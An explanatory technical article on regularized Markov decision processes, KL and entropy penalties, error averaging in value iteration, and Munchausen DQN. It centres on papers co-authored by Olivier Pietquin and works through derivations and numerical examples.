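# Olivier Pietquin on regularized MDPs, KL regularization and Munchausen reinforcement learning

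## What a regularized decision process is

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), and the textbook goal is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward on average. Many successful algorithms of the past decade change this goal slightly by subtracting a penalty based on how narrowly the policy concentrates on a few actions or how far it is from some other policy. Researchers call this regularization. A regularized MDP is an MDP whose definition of value includes such a penalty.

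Olivier Pietquin co-wrote three papers on such penalties while at Google Research. The Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that applies machine learning to animal communication, lists him as its chief scientist on its page *Olivier Pietquin*. He earned his doctorate in Mons, Belgium, was a professor of signal processing and machine learning in France, joined DeepMind in 2016, and became Google Brain's first hire in France. According to The Org's profile *Olivier Pietquin*, he left Google in December 2023 and was at the language-model company Cohere for the following year. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) provides the general framework. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno, Scherrer, Pietquin, Munos and Geist, 2020) studies penalties for moving away from the previous policy. *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin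 and Geist, 2020) uses related mathematics to build a game-playing agent. Pietquin is not the first author of any of them. All three papers examine how a penalty on the policy affects the solution and the errors an agent makes while reaching it, and how those effects could explain the penalty's success in practice.

### Policies, values and Bellman operators

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, so a steady reward of 1 per step totals 1/(1−γ). This total is called the horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

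A policy π gives each action a probability π(a|s) in each state. Its value function v_π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards. Its q-function q_π(s,a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and then follows π.

To compute these values, start from any guess v and look one step ahead:

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)]

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) q(s,a)

The map T_π is the Bellman evaluation operator. It is a γ-contraction, which means that applying it to two different guesses multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Repeated application therefore converges from any starting point to v_π, the only function that T_π leaves unchanged. At γ = 0.9, 44 applications reduce the initial error about a hundredfold.

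The Bellman optimality operator T∗ replaces the average over actions with a maximum over policies, which for an ordinary MDP is the q-value of the best action. It is also a γ-contraction, and its fixed point v∗ is the highest value any policy can reach. Value iteration applies T∗ repeatedly. Policy iteration alternates a greedy step, which picks the best policy for the current q-function, with an evaluation step, which computes that policy's value in full. Modified policy iteration generalizes both by applying T_π m times in each evaluation step, where m = 1 gives value iteration and m = ∞ gives policy iteration.

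Most of the penalties in use are based on two measures, entropy and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) ln π(a), is zero when the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, ln|A|, when all |A| actions are equally likely. The KL divergence, KL(π‖μ) = Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a)/μ(a)], measures how far π is from another distribution μ and is zero only when the two are equal. If μ is uniform, the divergence equals ln|A| − H(π), so a bonus for entropy is the same as a penalty for departing from the uniform policy, up to a constant.

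### Putting the penalty inside the operator

Before 2019, algorithms with entropy or KL penalties came with separate derivations and separate proofs, where they had proofs at all. Geist and colleagues observed that dynamic programming, the family of methods just described, follows entirely from the evaluation operator. Change that operator and the rest can be rebuilt around it. Their change is a single subtraction:

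(T_π,Ω v)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) q(s,a) − Ω(π(·|s))

The regularizer Ω is any strongly convex function of the action probabilities, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

The matching optimality operator again takes the maximum over policies, one state at a time:

Ω∗(q) = max over π of [Σₐ π(a) q(a) − Ω(π)]

This is the Legendre-Fenchel transform of Ω, also known as its convex conjugate. In a regularized MDP it replaces the plain maximum of an ordinary MDP. Since Ω is strongly convex, exactly one policy, the greedy policy, attains the maximum that defines Ω∗. The gradient of Ω∗ is that policy, because raising one action's q-value by a tiny amount δ raises the maximum by δ times the action's probability, plus a term of order δ² from re-optimizing the policy. So the greedy policy varies smoothly with q, whereas an ordinary greedy policy can jump from one action to another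 when two q-values cross.

Take negative entropy with weight τ, Ω(π) = τ Σₐ π(a) ln π(a). At the maximum, the derivative q(a) − τ(ln π(a) + 1) must be the same for every action, since otherwise shifting probability between two actions would improve the total. Hence π(a) is proportional to exp(q(a)/τ), the softmax policy. Substituting it back gives

Ω∗(q) = τ ln Σₐ exp(q(a)/τ)

This log-sum-exp function is a smoothed maximum. It exceeds the largest q-value by at most τ ln|A|, so it approaches the largest q-value as τ goes to zero.

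Softmax gives every action a positive probability, even poor ones. The negative Tsallis entropy, Ω(π) = ½(Σₐ π(a)² − 1), instead gives the sparsemax policy, which can assign poor actions a probability of exactly zero. The conjugate of this Ω has a more complicated formula, but the general theory doesn't require a simple one.

The regularized operators keep the useful properties of the ordinary ones. A higher guess still yields a higher output, and adding a constant c to the guess still adds γc to the result. Both operators are still γ-contractions. For the evaluation operator, the proof takes one line, because Ω(π) cancels in T_π,Ω v₁ − T_π,Ω v₂. Every policy therefore has a well-defined regularized value, equal to its ordinary value in a problem where each state's reward is reduced by Ω(π(·|s)). There is also a single optimal policy, the regularized greedy policy for the optimal value function,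 whereas an ordinary MDP can have many optimal policies because actions can tie.

*A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) preceded the 2019 framework and used the average reward per step. Neu and colleagues wrote the problem as a linear program whose unknowns are the long-run frequencies of state-action pairs, and subtracted a convex function of those frequencies from the objective. When that function is the conditional entropy of actions given states, the dual program becomes a set of Bellman equations with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. They used this to examine existing algorithms and argued that a popular entropy-regularized policy gradient method, due to Mnih and colleagues (2016), may fail to converge. Geist and colleagues describe their 2019 work as complementary. They treat discounted rewards, penalize the policy state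 by state, allow regularizers other than entropy, and analyze how approximation errors carry through the iterations.

### What the penalty costs

A regularized MDP is a different problem, so its best policy is in general not the best policy for the original one. Suppose Ω always lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. Geist and colleagues proved that the regularized optimum, judged by the original rewards alone, loses at most

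(U − L)/(1 − γ)

The argument has two steps. Subtracting at most U per step lowers the optimal value by at most U/(1−γ). Removing the penalty from the regularized optimal policy's value then lowers that value by at most −L/(1−γ). For entropy with weight τ, U is 0 and L is −τ ln|A|, so the bound is τ ln|A|/(1−γ). It grows linearly with τ and the horizon, but only logarithmically with the number of actions.

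A small example shows how loose this can be. It has one state and two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and both lead back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, always taking the better action gives a discounted return of 10. The actions differ only in their immediate reward, so their q-values differ by exactly 1, and the softmax policy takes the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/τ)).

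| Weight τ | Probability of the better action | Value lost, out of 10 | Discounted entropy bonus | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.69 | 5.82 | 6.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 3.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.067 | 0.080 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.69 |

At τ = 0.5 the policy's loss is 1.19 and the bound is 3.47. At τ = 0.1 the loss is about 0.0005 and the bound is 0.69, more than a thousand times larger. The fourth column shows where most of this gap comes from. The regularized optimal policy loses no more reward than it gains in entropy bonus, so τH(π)/(1−γ) is also an upper bound on the loss in this problem. The general bound replaces the policy's entropy with the largest possible value, ln 2. That value is far too high when τ is small, because the policy is then almost deterministic and has almost no entropy.

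Müller and Cayci (2024) showed in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that, for MDPs in general, the loss shrinks like e^(−Δ/τ), up to a factor polynomial in 1/τ, and they proved a lower bound of the same form. Δ is the smallest action gap, the least amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of the best action in its state. In the example Δ is 1, and e^(−1/τ) drops from 0.135 to 0.000045 as τ goes from 0.5 to 0.1.

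The exponential comes from how the optimal regularized policy changes as t = 1/τ grows. Müller and Cayci showed that this policy follows a gradient flow, a continuous form of gradient ascent, on the unregularized reward. Each action's probability changes at a rate proportional to that probability times the action's advantage, which is its q-value minus the value of the state. Once a bad action's advantage has settled near a negative constant, its probability decays exponentially in t. If several policies are optimal for that reward, the regularized policy converges to the one closest to the reference policy, which for a plain entropy bonus is the most random of them.

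The 2019 bound is still useful after this result because the exponential rate depends on the gap, which may be tiny. If the worse action in the example has a reward of 0.872 instead of 0, then at τ = 0.1 the softmax policy takes the better action only 78% of the time and loses 0.28, about 600 times more than before. A gap of about 1.28τ causes a loss proportional to τ at every τ, so no bound that ignores the gap can shrink faster than in proportion to τ. With two actions, the 2019 bound is within a factor of 2.5 of the best possible. The 2024 upper bound also has large explicit constants, so for the original example it falls below the simple linear bound only when τ is under about 0.03.

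In practice, one chooses the weight τ without knowing the gaps. Geist and colleagues note that too high a weight gives a solution far from the original one, while too low a weight loses whatever benefit regularization offers. Instead of fixing the weight, one can lower it as learning proceeds. They show that, without approximation errors, the average loss in the original problem over K iterations falls like (ln K)/K if the weight at iteration k falls like 1/k, and like 1/√K if the weight falls like 1/√k.

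### Algorithms inside the framework

Since the regularized operators behave like the ordinary ones, modified policy iteration also works with them. Each iteration takes the regularized greedy policy for the current values and then applies the regularized evaluation operator m times. Two widely used algorithms of the late 2010s are instances of this scheme with m = 1 and entropy as the regularizer.

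Soft Q-learning merges the two steps. A neural network stores the q-function. For each observed transition from s to s′ after action a, with reward r, training moves q(s,a) towards the target r + γΩ∗(q(s′,·)). An older copy of the network supplies the q-values in the target. With entropy regularization, Ω∗ is the log-sum-exp. Replacing it with the maximum recovers ordinary Q-learning.

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), introduced by Haarnoja and colleagues in 2018, keeps the steps separate. It is often used for continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, where summing exp(q/τ) over every action is impossible. SAC therefore represents the policy with a second network, trained to minimize the KL divergence between the policy and the softmax of the current q-function. The q-network then learns from the target r + γ(E[q(s′,a′)] + τH(π(·|s′))), with a′ drawn from the policy network. If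 the policy network matched the softmax exactly, this target would equal the one in soft Q-learning. Haarnoja and colleagues presented SAC as a form of policy iteration, but Geist and colleagues place it closer to value iteration because each update applies the evaluation operator only once.

The same method works for regularizers whose conjugate has no usable formula, because one can train the policy network directly to maximize the expected q-value minus Ω. The framework also covers a regularizer that changes at every iteration because it measures distance from the previous policy, although the proofs then need additional arguments.

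*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) applies regularization to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot see the full state. The agent acts on a running summary of its history, such as the last few observations or the memory of a recurrent network. Two histories with the same summary can have different futures, so the summary generally lacks the Markov property and the usual convergence proofs for Q-learning fail. Sinha and colleagues collected data with a fixed behaviour policy and updated a table of q-values with Ω∗ in place of the maximum. They proved that the table converges with probability one if the learning rates decay suitably and every pair of summary and action keeps recurring.

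The limit is the solution of an artificial regularized MDP whose states are the summaries. The rewards and transitions for each summary are averages over hidden states, weighted by how often each occurs with that summary under the behaviour policy. A different behaviour policy would therefore lead to a different solution, and the theorem does not guarantee that any of these solutions gives the best available policy. Regularization has an advantage here because it typically leads to a stochastic policy, whereas ordinary Q-learning leads to a deterministic one. Under partial observation, a stochastic policy can outperform every deterministic policy that uses the same summary.

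### Errors, and what the theory leaves unexplained

Real agents never apply the operators exactly. They estimate expectations from samples and fit networks imperfectly, so each evaluation step carries an approximation error ε, and the greedy step may carry an error ε′ of its own. Geist and colleagues traced both through regularized modified policy iteration. Measured by the largest error over all states, the loss after k iterations is at most

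(2/(1−γ)) Σᵢ γ^i ‖ε_{k−i}‖ + (1/(1−γ)) Σᵢ γ^i ‖ε′_{k−i}‖ + (2γ^k/(1−γ)) ‖v∗,Ω − v₀‖

where the first sum runs from i = 1 to k−1 and the second from i = 0. The last term is the effect of the initial guess v₀, which fades exponentially. Recent errors weigh most, and older ones fade by a factor γ per iteration. If every evaluation error has size ε and every greedy error has size ε′, the bound settles at (2γε + ε′)/(1−γ)², quadratic in the horizon. With γ = 0.9, evaluation errors of just 0.01 per iteration could cost as much as 1.8. This loss is relative to the regularized optimum, so the cost of the penalty itself comes on top.

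The formula matches the known one for unregularized modified policy iteration, with regularized quantities in place of ordinary ones. Geist and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as "no better nor worse" than the unregularized one. They write that it justifies using regularization but does not explain the good empirical results of the algorithms that use it.

They offered two guesses. The first is that regularized policies are more random and so spread over more states. Versions of the bound that average over states contain concentrability coefficients, which account for the mismatch between the states where the errors were measured and the states that later policies can reach. More random policies may keep these coefficients small. The second guess is that the penalty makes the greedy step easier to carry out accurately, which would reduce ε′. They left testing both guesses to future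 work.

Other explanations lie outside this kind of analysis. Müller and Cayci cite results that entropy smooths the optimization landscape and that policy gradient methods converge exponentially fast with it. They also estimate the error that the penalty introduces, and show that for the natural policy gradient, a variant that accounts for the geometry of the policy space, the total error relative to the original problem falls exponentially in the square root of the number of iterations. This gain in optimization speed assumes exact gradients, so it leaves open how a penalty would help an agent cope with noisy estimates of its q-function.

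The 2019 bound adds up the sizes of the errors, so an overestimate in one iteration cannot offset an underestimate in the next. Vieillard and colleagues, in *Leverage the Average*, later removed this weakness for penalties on divergence from the previous policy, but acknowledged that their analysis does not explain why entropy helps when it is the only regularizer.

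## Why penalizing change from the last policy averages out errors

A penalty on the distance from the previous policy shrinks to zero once the policy stops changing, so it avoids the bias of a fixed regularizer. Geist and colleagues analyzed such a penalty in the second half of their 2019 paper and found no advantage over ordinary dynamic programming. A year later, Vieillard and colleagues found an advantage by rewriting the same scheme as an average over all past q-functions.

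### The mirror descent scheme

At iteration k the agent has a q-function q_k and a policy π_k. In each state, the greedy step picks the new policy that maximizes

Σₐ π(a) q_k(a) − λ KL(π‖π_k)

where the weight λ sets the price of change. This is the previous-policy penalty. Geist and colleagues allowed any Bregman divergence, a family of distance measures in which each strongly convex function generates one member. Negative entropy generates the KL divergence. The greedy step then has the form of mirror descent, an optimization method that follows a gradient while penalizing divergence from the last iterate, with q_k in the role of the gradient. The evaluation step may subtract the same penalty or leave it out, which gives two variants of the scheme.

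Several known algorithms are closely related. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO; Schulman and colleagues, 2015) sets a hard limit on the KL divergence instead of penalizing it, and evaluates each policy without a penalty. Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO; Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2018) computes the solution of the greedy step at sampled states and trains a network to imitate it, and also leaves the penalty out of the evaluation. Dynamic Policy Programming (DPP; Azar, Gómez and Kappen, 2012) is a form of value iteration with the penalty in both steps, rewritten so that a single function represents both the q-values and the logarithm of the policy.

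Geist and colleagues bounded this scheme's regret, the loss v∗ − v_{π_k} summed over K iterations. The penalty contributes λ[KL(π∗‖π_k) − KL(π∗‖π_{k+1})] at each iteration, where π∗ is an optimal policy. Successive terms cancel in the sum, leaving at most λ ln|A| if the initial policy is uniform. The average loss therefore falls as 1/K when there are no errors. With errors, its bound converges to the same limit as with a fixed regularizer or no penalty, and that limit is quadratic in the horizon.

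This bound, too, adds up the sizes of the errors, so it cannot show any benefit from errors that cancel. Azar and colleagues already had a bound for DPP that used the size of the summed errors. Geist and colleagues called this form "much better" and left open whether it extended to their scheme.

### A softmax over every past q-function

The 2020 result starts from the exact solution of the greedy step with the KL penalty:

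π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(q_k(s,a)/λ)

The policy π_k has the same form, with π_{k−1} and q_{k−1} on the right. Substituting repeatedly, back to a uniform π_0, gives

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ exp((q_0(s,a) + … + q_k(s,a))/λ)

So the penalized policy is a softmax over the sum of all past q-functions, even though each update penalizes only the change from the last policy. Equivalently, it is a softmax over their average h_k with temperature λ/(k+1). As k grows, the temperature falls and the policy approaches the greedy policy for h_k. Convex optimization researchers call this form dual averaging. Neu and colleagues had treated mirror descent and dual averaging as two families of algorithms for regularized MDPs.

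Suppose one action's true value is 0.5 higher than another's, and each estimate of either value has an independent error of +1 or −1. Using only the latest estimates ranks the two actions wrongly one time in four, while using averages of 100 such estimates ranks them wrongly about one time in 5,000.

Averaging the estimates is only part of the argument, because an error in one q-function also enters the targets for all later ones. Vieillard and colleagues showed that these knock-on effects cancel when the evaluation step includes the penalty. Let S_k be the sum q_0 + … + q_k, and let M_k(s) = λ ln Σₐ exp(S_k(s,a)/λ) be its smoothed maximum. The penalized value of the greedy policy in state s is then exactly M_k(s) − M_{k−1}(s), so the update is

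q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[M_k(s′) − M_{k−1}(s′)] + ε_{k+1}(s,a)

Adding the updates for q_1 to q_{k+1} removes every intermediate M:

q_1 + … + q_{k+1} = (k+1) r + γ E[M_k(s′)] − γλ ln|A| + (ε_1 + … + ε_{k+1})

Dividing this by k+1 gives almost the Bellman optimality equation for the average q-function. The errors appear in it only as an average, and the leftover terms shrink like 1/k.

### The two bounds side by side

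For value iteration with the previous-policy penalty, the largest loss over all states and actions satisfies

‖q∗ − q_{π_k}‖ ≤ (2/(1−γ)) ‖(1/k) Σⱼ εⱼ‖ + (4/(1−γ)) v_max^λ / k

with v_max^λ = (r_max + λ ln|A|)/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest reward. Without the penalty, the standard bound is

‖q∗ − q_{π_k}‖ ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)²) · (1−γ) Σⱼ γ^{k−j} ‖εⱼ‖ + (2/(1−γ)) γ^k v_max

where v_max = r_max/(1−γ). The sums run from j = 1 to k. The first bound contains the norm of the average error, and the second a discounted average of the norms.

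The error term also loses a factor of the horizon. If a function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation to within e, its greedy policy loses at most 2e/(1−γ). The average q-function changes by only about 1/k per iteration, so it eventually satisfies the equation to within little more than the average error. In ordinary value iteration, new errors keep changing the q-function, and the mismatch can grow to the order of ε/(1−γ), which adds a second horizon factor. Only the error term improves, since the initial-error term stays quadratic in the horizon because v_max^λ also contains a factor of 1/(1−γ).

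With γ = 0.9, k = 100 and independent errors of +1 or −1, the average error in any one entry of the q-table is typically about 0.1. Multiplying this by 20 gives an error term of about 2. The norm is the largest absolute entry, so the term grows with the size of the table. With 120 state-action pairs, the largest average is nearly 0.3 and the term is between 5 and 6. In the standard bound, every error has norm 1, so the discounted average of the norms is almost exactly 1 and the error term is 180. That bound is uninformative if rewards lie between −1 and 1, because no policy can then lose more than 20.

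The penalty slows convergence because the effect of the initial guess fades like 1/k instead of γ^k, and more slowly still when λ is large. In the same example with r_max = 1, the initial-error term after 100 iterations is at least 4 with the penalty and about 0.005 without it. The penalty compares better for long horizons. At γ = 0.99 and small λ, the term is smaller with the penalty from the third iteration to roughly the 560th.

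Vieillard and colleagues checked the bound on 100 random MDPs with 30 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, drawing one sample per state-action pair at each of 800 iterations. Ordinary value iteration never settled, while the penalized version converged to the optimum. Larger values of λ slowed convergence but also made it somewhat steadier, an effect the bound does not explain.

Speedy Q-learning, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2011, and DPP already had bounds that average errors, but those bounds depend quadratically on the horizon. Speedy Q-learning is the limit of the averaging form as λ goes to zero. The mirror descent form instead becomes ordinary value iteration in that limit, so the two forms are equivalent only for positive λ.

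### Adding entropy

Many practical agents also reward entropy, with weight τ. The greedy step then gives π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^w exp(q_k/(λ+τ)), where w = λ/(λ+τ) is the averaging weight. Raising the old policy to a power below 1 shrinks the influence of older q-functions at each iteration. The policy becomes a softmax, at temperature τ, over a moving average:

h_k = w h_{k−1} + (1−w) q_k

A q-function from j iterations ago has weight (1−w)w^j, so the average covers roughly the last 1/(1−w) iterations. Vieillard and colleagues showed that h_k follows entropy-regularized value iteration, except that a moving average of the errors, with the same weight w, replaces each single error. The bound therefore has the standard form, quadratic in the horizon, but with smaller errors. It limits the distance to the entropy-regularized optimum, since the entropy bonus does not vanish as the policy settles.

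For independent errors of variance 1, the moving average has a long-run variance of (1−w)/(1+w). The table continues the example with γ = 0.9, again using the typical error in a single entry. The last column, w^100, is the fraction of the starting point left after 100 iterations.

| Averaging weight w | Typical averaged error | Error term in the bound | w^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (entropy alone) | 1 | 200 | 0 |
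| 0.9 | 0.23 | 46 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 14 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.022 | 4.5 | 0.90 |

A high w suppresses noise but slows early learning, and the experiments on random MDPs showed the same trade-off. At any fixed w below 1, some noise remains however long the agent runs. With entropy regularization alone, w is zero and the bound is essentially the same as without regularization.

The error term depends on λ and τ only through their ratio. Making τ tiny and shrinking λ in proportion therefore keeps the chosen w and removes nearly all of the bias that entropy causes.

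### What the proof assumes

The proof covers evaluation steps that apply the Bellman operator once (m = 1), and the extension to longer evaluations was still open in 2020. TRPO evaluates policies in full and MPO uses multi-step returns, and both leave the penalty out of the evaluation, so the bound doesn't directly apply to either. For the version without entropy, the q-functions must also stay within the range of possible values. An agent can enforce this by clipping them, but the effect of clipping then counts as part of the error.

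Errors cancel only if they average to zero, as they do when every iteration uses fresh, independent samples. They don't cancel if a neural network always overrates the same rarely tried action. If the error in some entry is b at every iteration, the average error stays at b however many iterations are run. The bound is then 20b at γ = 0.9, still lower than the 180b without the penalty, but the policy need not converge to the optimum. Successive networks that share an architecture and much of their training data may well have errors of this kind. Vieillard and colleagues studied how errors propagate, not how to keep them small or unbiased.

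In practice, the most important assumption is that the greedy step is exact. With a table or a linear function, the agent can add up the q-values or weight vectors, but with neural networks it would have to store every past network and run all of them at each decision. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) points out this problem and proposes training one network to approximate the average directly. *StaQ* (2025) instead keeps a limited number of past q-functions and gives convergence results for a policy update that adds no error of its own. The Munchausen method makes the greedy step exact by moving the log-policy into the reward.

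### Tests with neural networks

Because the equivalence breaks down when a network approximates the greedy step, Vieillard and colleagues tested several ways of carrying it out. They began with the deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 agent that approximates value iteration with a neural network, and kept the settings that worked best for plain DQN. To this they added a second network for the greedy step, in one of three versions:

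- The direct version trains a policy network to maximize the penalized objective, much as TRPO does.
- The indirect version computes the exact solution from the current networks and trains a policy network to match it, much as MPO does.
- The averaging version trains a network to track the moving average of q-functions and takes its softmax.

Each version ran with and without the penalties in the evaluation step, over a grid of values for w and τ. The main tests were Cartpole, a simple pole-balancing task, and the Atari game Asterix. Each setting ran with 10 random seeds on Cartpole and 3 on Asterix. The score was the average return over all of training.

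Most settings beat DQN, some by a wide margin. For a given entropy weight, medium to large values of w usually did best, although too strong a KL penalty hurt the direct version on Asterix. KL alone reached about the same best scores as KL and entropy together, and Vieillard and colleagues concluded that KL alone might be sufficient, and better than entropy alone. Including the penalties in the evaluation step widened the range of good settings, mainly when the entropy weight was large, but made little difference without entropy.

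The direct version of the greedy step did better across the grid as a whole, but the indirect version had the single best score in both environments by a small margin. The Asterix runs used only three seeds, too few to read much into such a margin. Averaging returns over training can also hide a late collapse, and the Atari training curves show a drop for the direct version when its evaluation step lacked the penalties. Results on Lunar Lander, Breakout and Seaquest followed the same general pattern.

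These experiments are stronger evidence that the KL penalty helps than that it helps by averaging out errors, because they measured returns and did not test whether errors in the networks cancelled. Vieillard and colleagues suggest the penalty may also help with exploration, since starting from a uniform policy, it keeps early behaviour random and lets exploration decline as training goes on.

### How many samples the scheme needs

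An error bound takes the errors as given. The number of samples needed to make them small enough is a separate question, which Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, answered for finite MDPs. Pietquin is the eleventh of its 13 authors. They assumed a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair the agent asks about. Writing H for the horizon 1/(1−γ) and |S| for the number of states, they proved that value iteration with both penalties finds a policy within δ of optimal using about

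|S||A|H³/δ²

samples, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, which is the meaning of "minimax optimal". Standard Q-learning needs a further factor of H. Earlier algorithms that update values directly, without building a model of the MDP, had matched the optimal rate only with special variance-reduction steps.

In this proof, the KL penalty averages out sampling noise. The entropy term keeps w below 1, so the initial error fades geometrically and the agent can use its samples for fewer, more accurate updates. Kozuno and colleagues let λ and τ both go to zero at a fixed w, which leaves no bias in the target. They also bounded the noise more tightly. The noise at a state-action pair is proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value, and these deviations cannot all be large along a trajectory. Their discounted sum is at most √(2H³), compared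 with H² from a cruder argument. This reduces the error by a factor of √H and the number of samples needed by a factor of H.

The guarantee holds only for high accuracy. It covers the last policy when δ is at most 1/H. For a policy that changes over time, using the newest policy for the first step, the one before it for the second and so on, the limit rises to 1/√H. The agent must then store all of these policies. With KL alone, the limit is 1/H². At γ = 0.99, these limits are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.0001, on a problem whose values can reach 100. Kozuno and colleagues do not know whether the narrow range comes from the algorithm or from their proof.

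A penalty measured from a fixed reference policy has different sample requirements. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) studied an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from samples and solves the penalized problem for the estimated MDP. When the penalty, with weight β, counts as part of the objective, about |S||A|H³/(δ·max(δ,β)) samples suffice for small δ, and no algorithm can do substantially better. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is 100 times fewer than without a penalty. The gain comes from the smoothness of the softmax policy, which makes the loss grow with the square of the errors in the q-function once they fall below β. The gain disappears if the goal is to maximize the original rewards, because β must then be smaller than δ to keep the bias acceptable, and the requirement returns to H³/δ² per state-action pair, as in the result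 of Kozuno and colleagues.

Averaging is also less effective once the agent has to generalize between states. *Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2023), on which Pietquin is eleventh of 15 authors, considers problems whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. It shows that fitting the q-function by ordinary least squares can make the penalized scheme suboptimal. The fit gives noisy targets the same weight as reliable ones, so noise from a few state-action pairs spreads to the rest. The paper's remedy is to run the scheme once to get a rough value function, use it to estimate how variable each target is, and run the scheme again with less weight on the noisier targets. This needs about d²H³/δ² samples for δ up to 1/H, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic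 factors.

On 300 random linear MDPs, weights based on the true variances brought the loss close to zero with 100 samples per update. Estimated weights also helped, but less than the true ones when the variance estimate used only 5,000 samples. Kitamura and colleagues then added a learned variance weight to DQN and to Munchausen DQN, a neural-network version of the penalized scheme. In small grid worlds, combining penalties with weighting gave the best results. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, weighting improved both agents in almost every game, with five seeds each.

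## Munchausen reinforcement learning: adding the log-policy to the reward

The Munchausen method adds to the reward the scaled logarithm of the probability that the agent's current policy gives to the action taken. This has the effect of penalizing changes from the previous policy, without storing any earlier policy.

Munchausen reinforcement learning extends bootstrapping, the practice of learning from one's own estimates. Q-learning uses its current estimate of the next state's value because the true value is unknown. Vieillard and colleagues pointed out that the agent's policy is another estimate it can learn from. Suppose an agent had an optimal policy that always takes the same action in each state. The log-probability of that action is ln 1 = 0, and that of every other action is −∞. Adding these log-probabilities to the reward would leave the best behaviour unchanged and immediately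 rule out every mistake. A learning agent has only its current policy, so it adds that policy's log-probabilities, scaled down. The name refers to Rudolf Erich Raspe's tales of Baron Munchausen, who pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

### From DQN to M-DQN

DQN trains q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ max over a′ of q(s′,a′)

The q-values come from an older copy of the network, the target network. Taking the maximum amounts to following a deterministic policy, which has infinite log-probabilities. The method therefore needs a stochastic policy first. Soft DQN, a version of soft Q-learning, uses the softmax of q/τ as its policy and adds an entropy bonus:

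r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) [q(s′,a′) − τ ln π(a′|s′)]

Munchausen DQN (M-DQN) adds the Munchausen term for the action just taken:

r + ατ ln π(a|s) + γ Σ π(a′|s′) [q(s′,a′) − τ ln π(a′|s′)]

α is a scaling factor between 0 and 1, and α = 0 gives soft DQN. The two logarithms enter with opposite signs. The entropy bonus favours an evenly spread policy in the next state, while the Munchausen term penalizes the current action if its probability is low.

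In their experiments, Vieillard and colleagues set α to 0.9 and τ to 0.03. The log-policy term added to the reward is about −0.003 for an action with probability 0.9 and −0.19 for one with probability 0.001. Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so the term barely changes the reward for likely actions but lowers it noticeably for very unlikely ones.

The logarithm has no lower limit, so the term can cause numerical trouble when the policy is almost deterministic. M-DQN therefore replaces τ ln π(a|s) with −1 whenever it is lower, which limits the penalty to 0.9. At τ = 0.03, this happens when the probability is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A softmax at this temperature produces such probabilities when an action's q-value is only 1 below the best.

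### The hidden KL penalty

In the notation of value iteration, the greedy step of the Munchausen method picks the policy π_{k+1} that maximizes Σₐ π(a) q_k(s,a) + τH(π). The evaluation step is

q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + ατ ln π_{k+1}(a|s) + γ E[Σ π_{k+1} (q_k − τ ln π_{k+1})] + ε_{k+1}(s,a)

where the sum runs over actions in the next state. Neither step mentions a KL divergence. To make it visible, define q′_k = q_k − ατ ln π_k and substitute q_k = q′_k + ατ ln π_k into the greedy step:

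Σ π q_k + τH(π) = Σ π q′_k + ατ Σ π ln π_k − τ Σ π ln π

= Σ π q′_k − ατ KL(π‖π_k) + (1−α)τ H(π)

The last line splits −τ Σ π ln π into two parts. A share α of it combines with the ln π_k term to form the KL divergence, and the rest remains as entropy. In the evaluation step, subtracting ατ ln π_{k+1} from both sides turns the left side into q′_{k+1}, and the same substitution on the right gives

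q′_{k+1} = r + γ E[Σ π_{k+1} q′_k − ατ KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k) + (1−α)τ H(π_{k+1})] + ε_{k+1}

With matching starting points and the same errors, Munchausen value iteration produces the same sequence of policies as the mirror descent scheme that uses both penalties in both the policy improvement and evaluation steps. The KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy has weight ατ, and the entropy term has weight (1−α)τ.

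The averaging weight w is ατ/(ατ + (1−α)τ), which equals α. In the Atari experiments, the previous-policy penalty has weight 0.027 and the entropy 0.003, so each policy depends on roughly the last ten q-functions. Each iteration is one refresh of the target network, which M-DQN performs every 8,000 steps, or about 6,000 times in a full training run. The average therefore covers only a short recent stretch of training.

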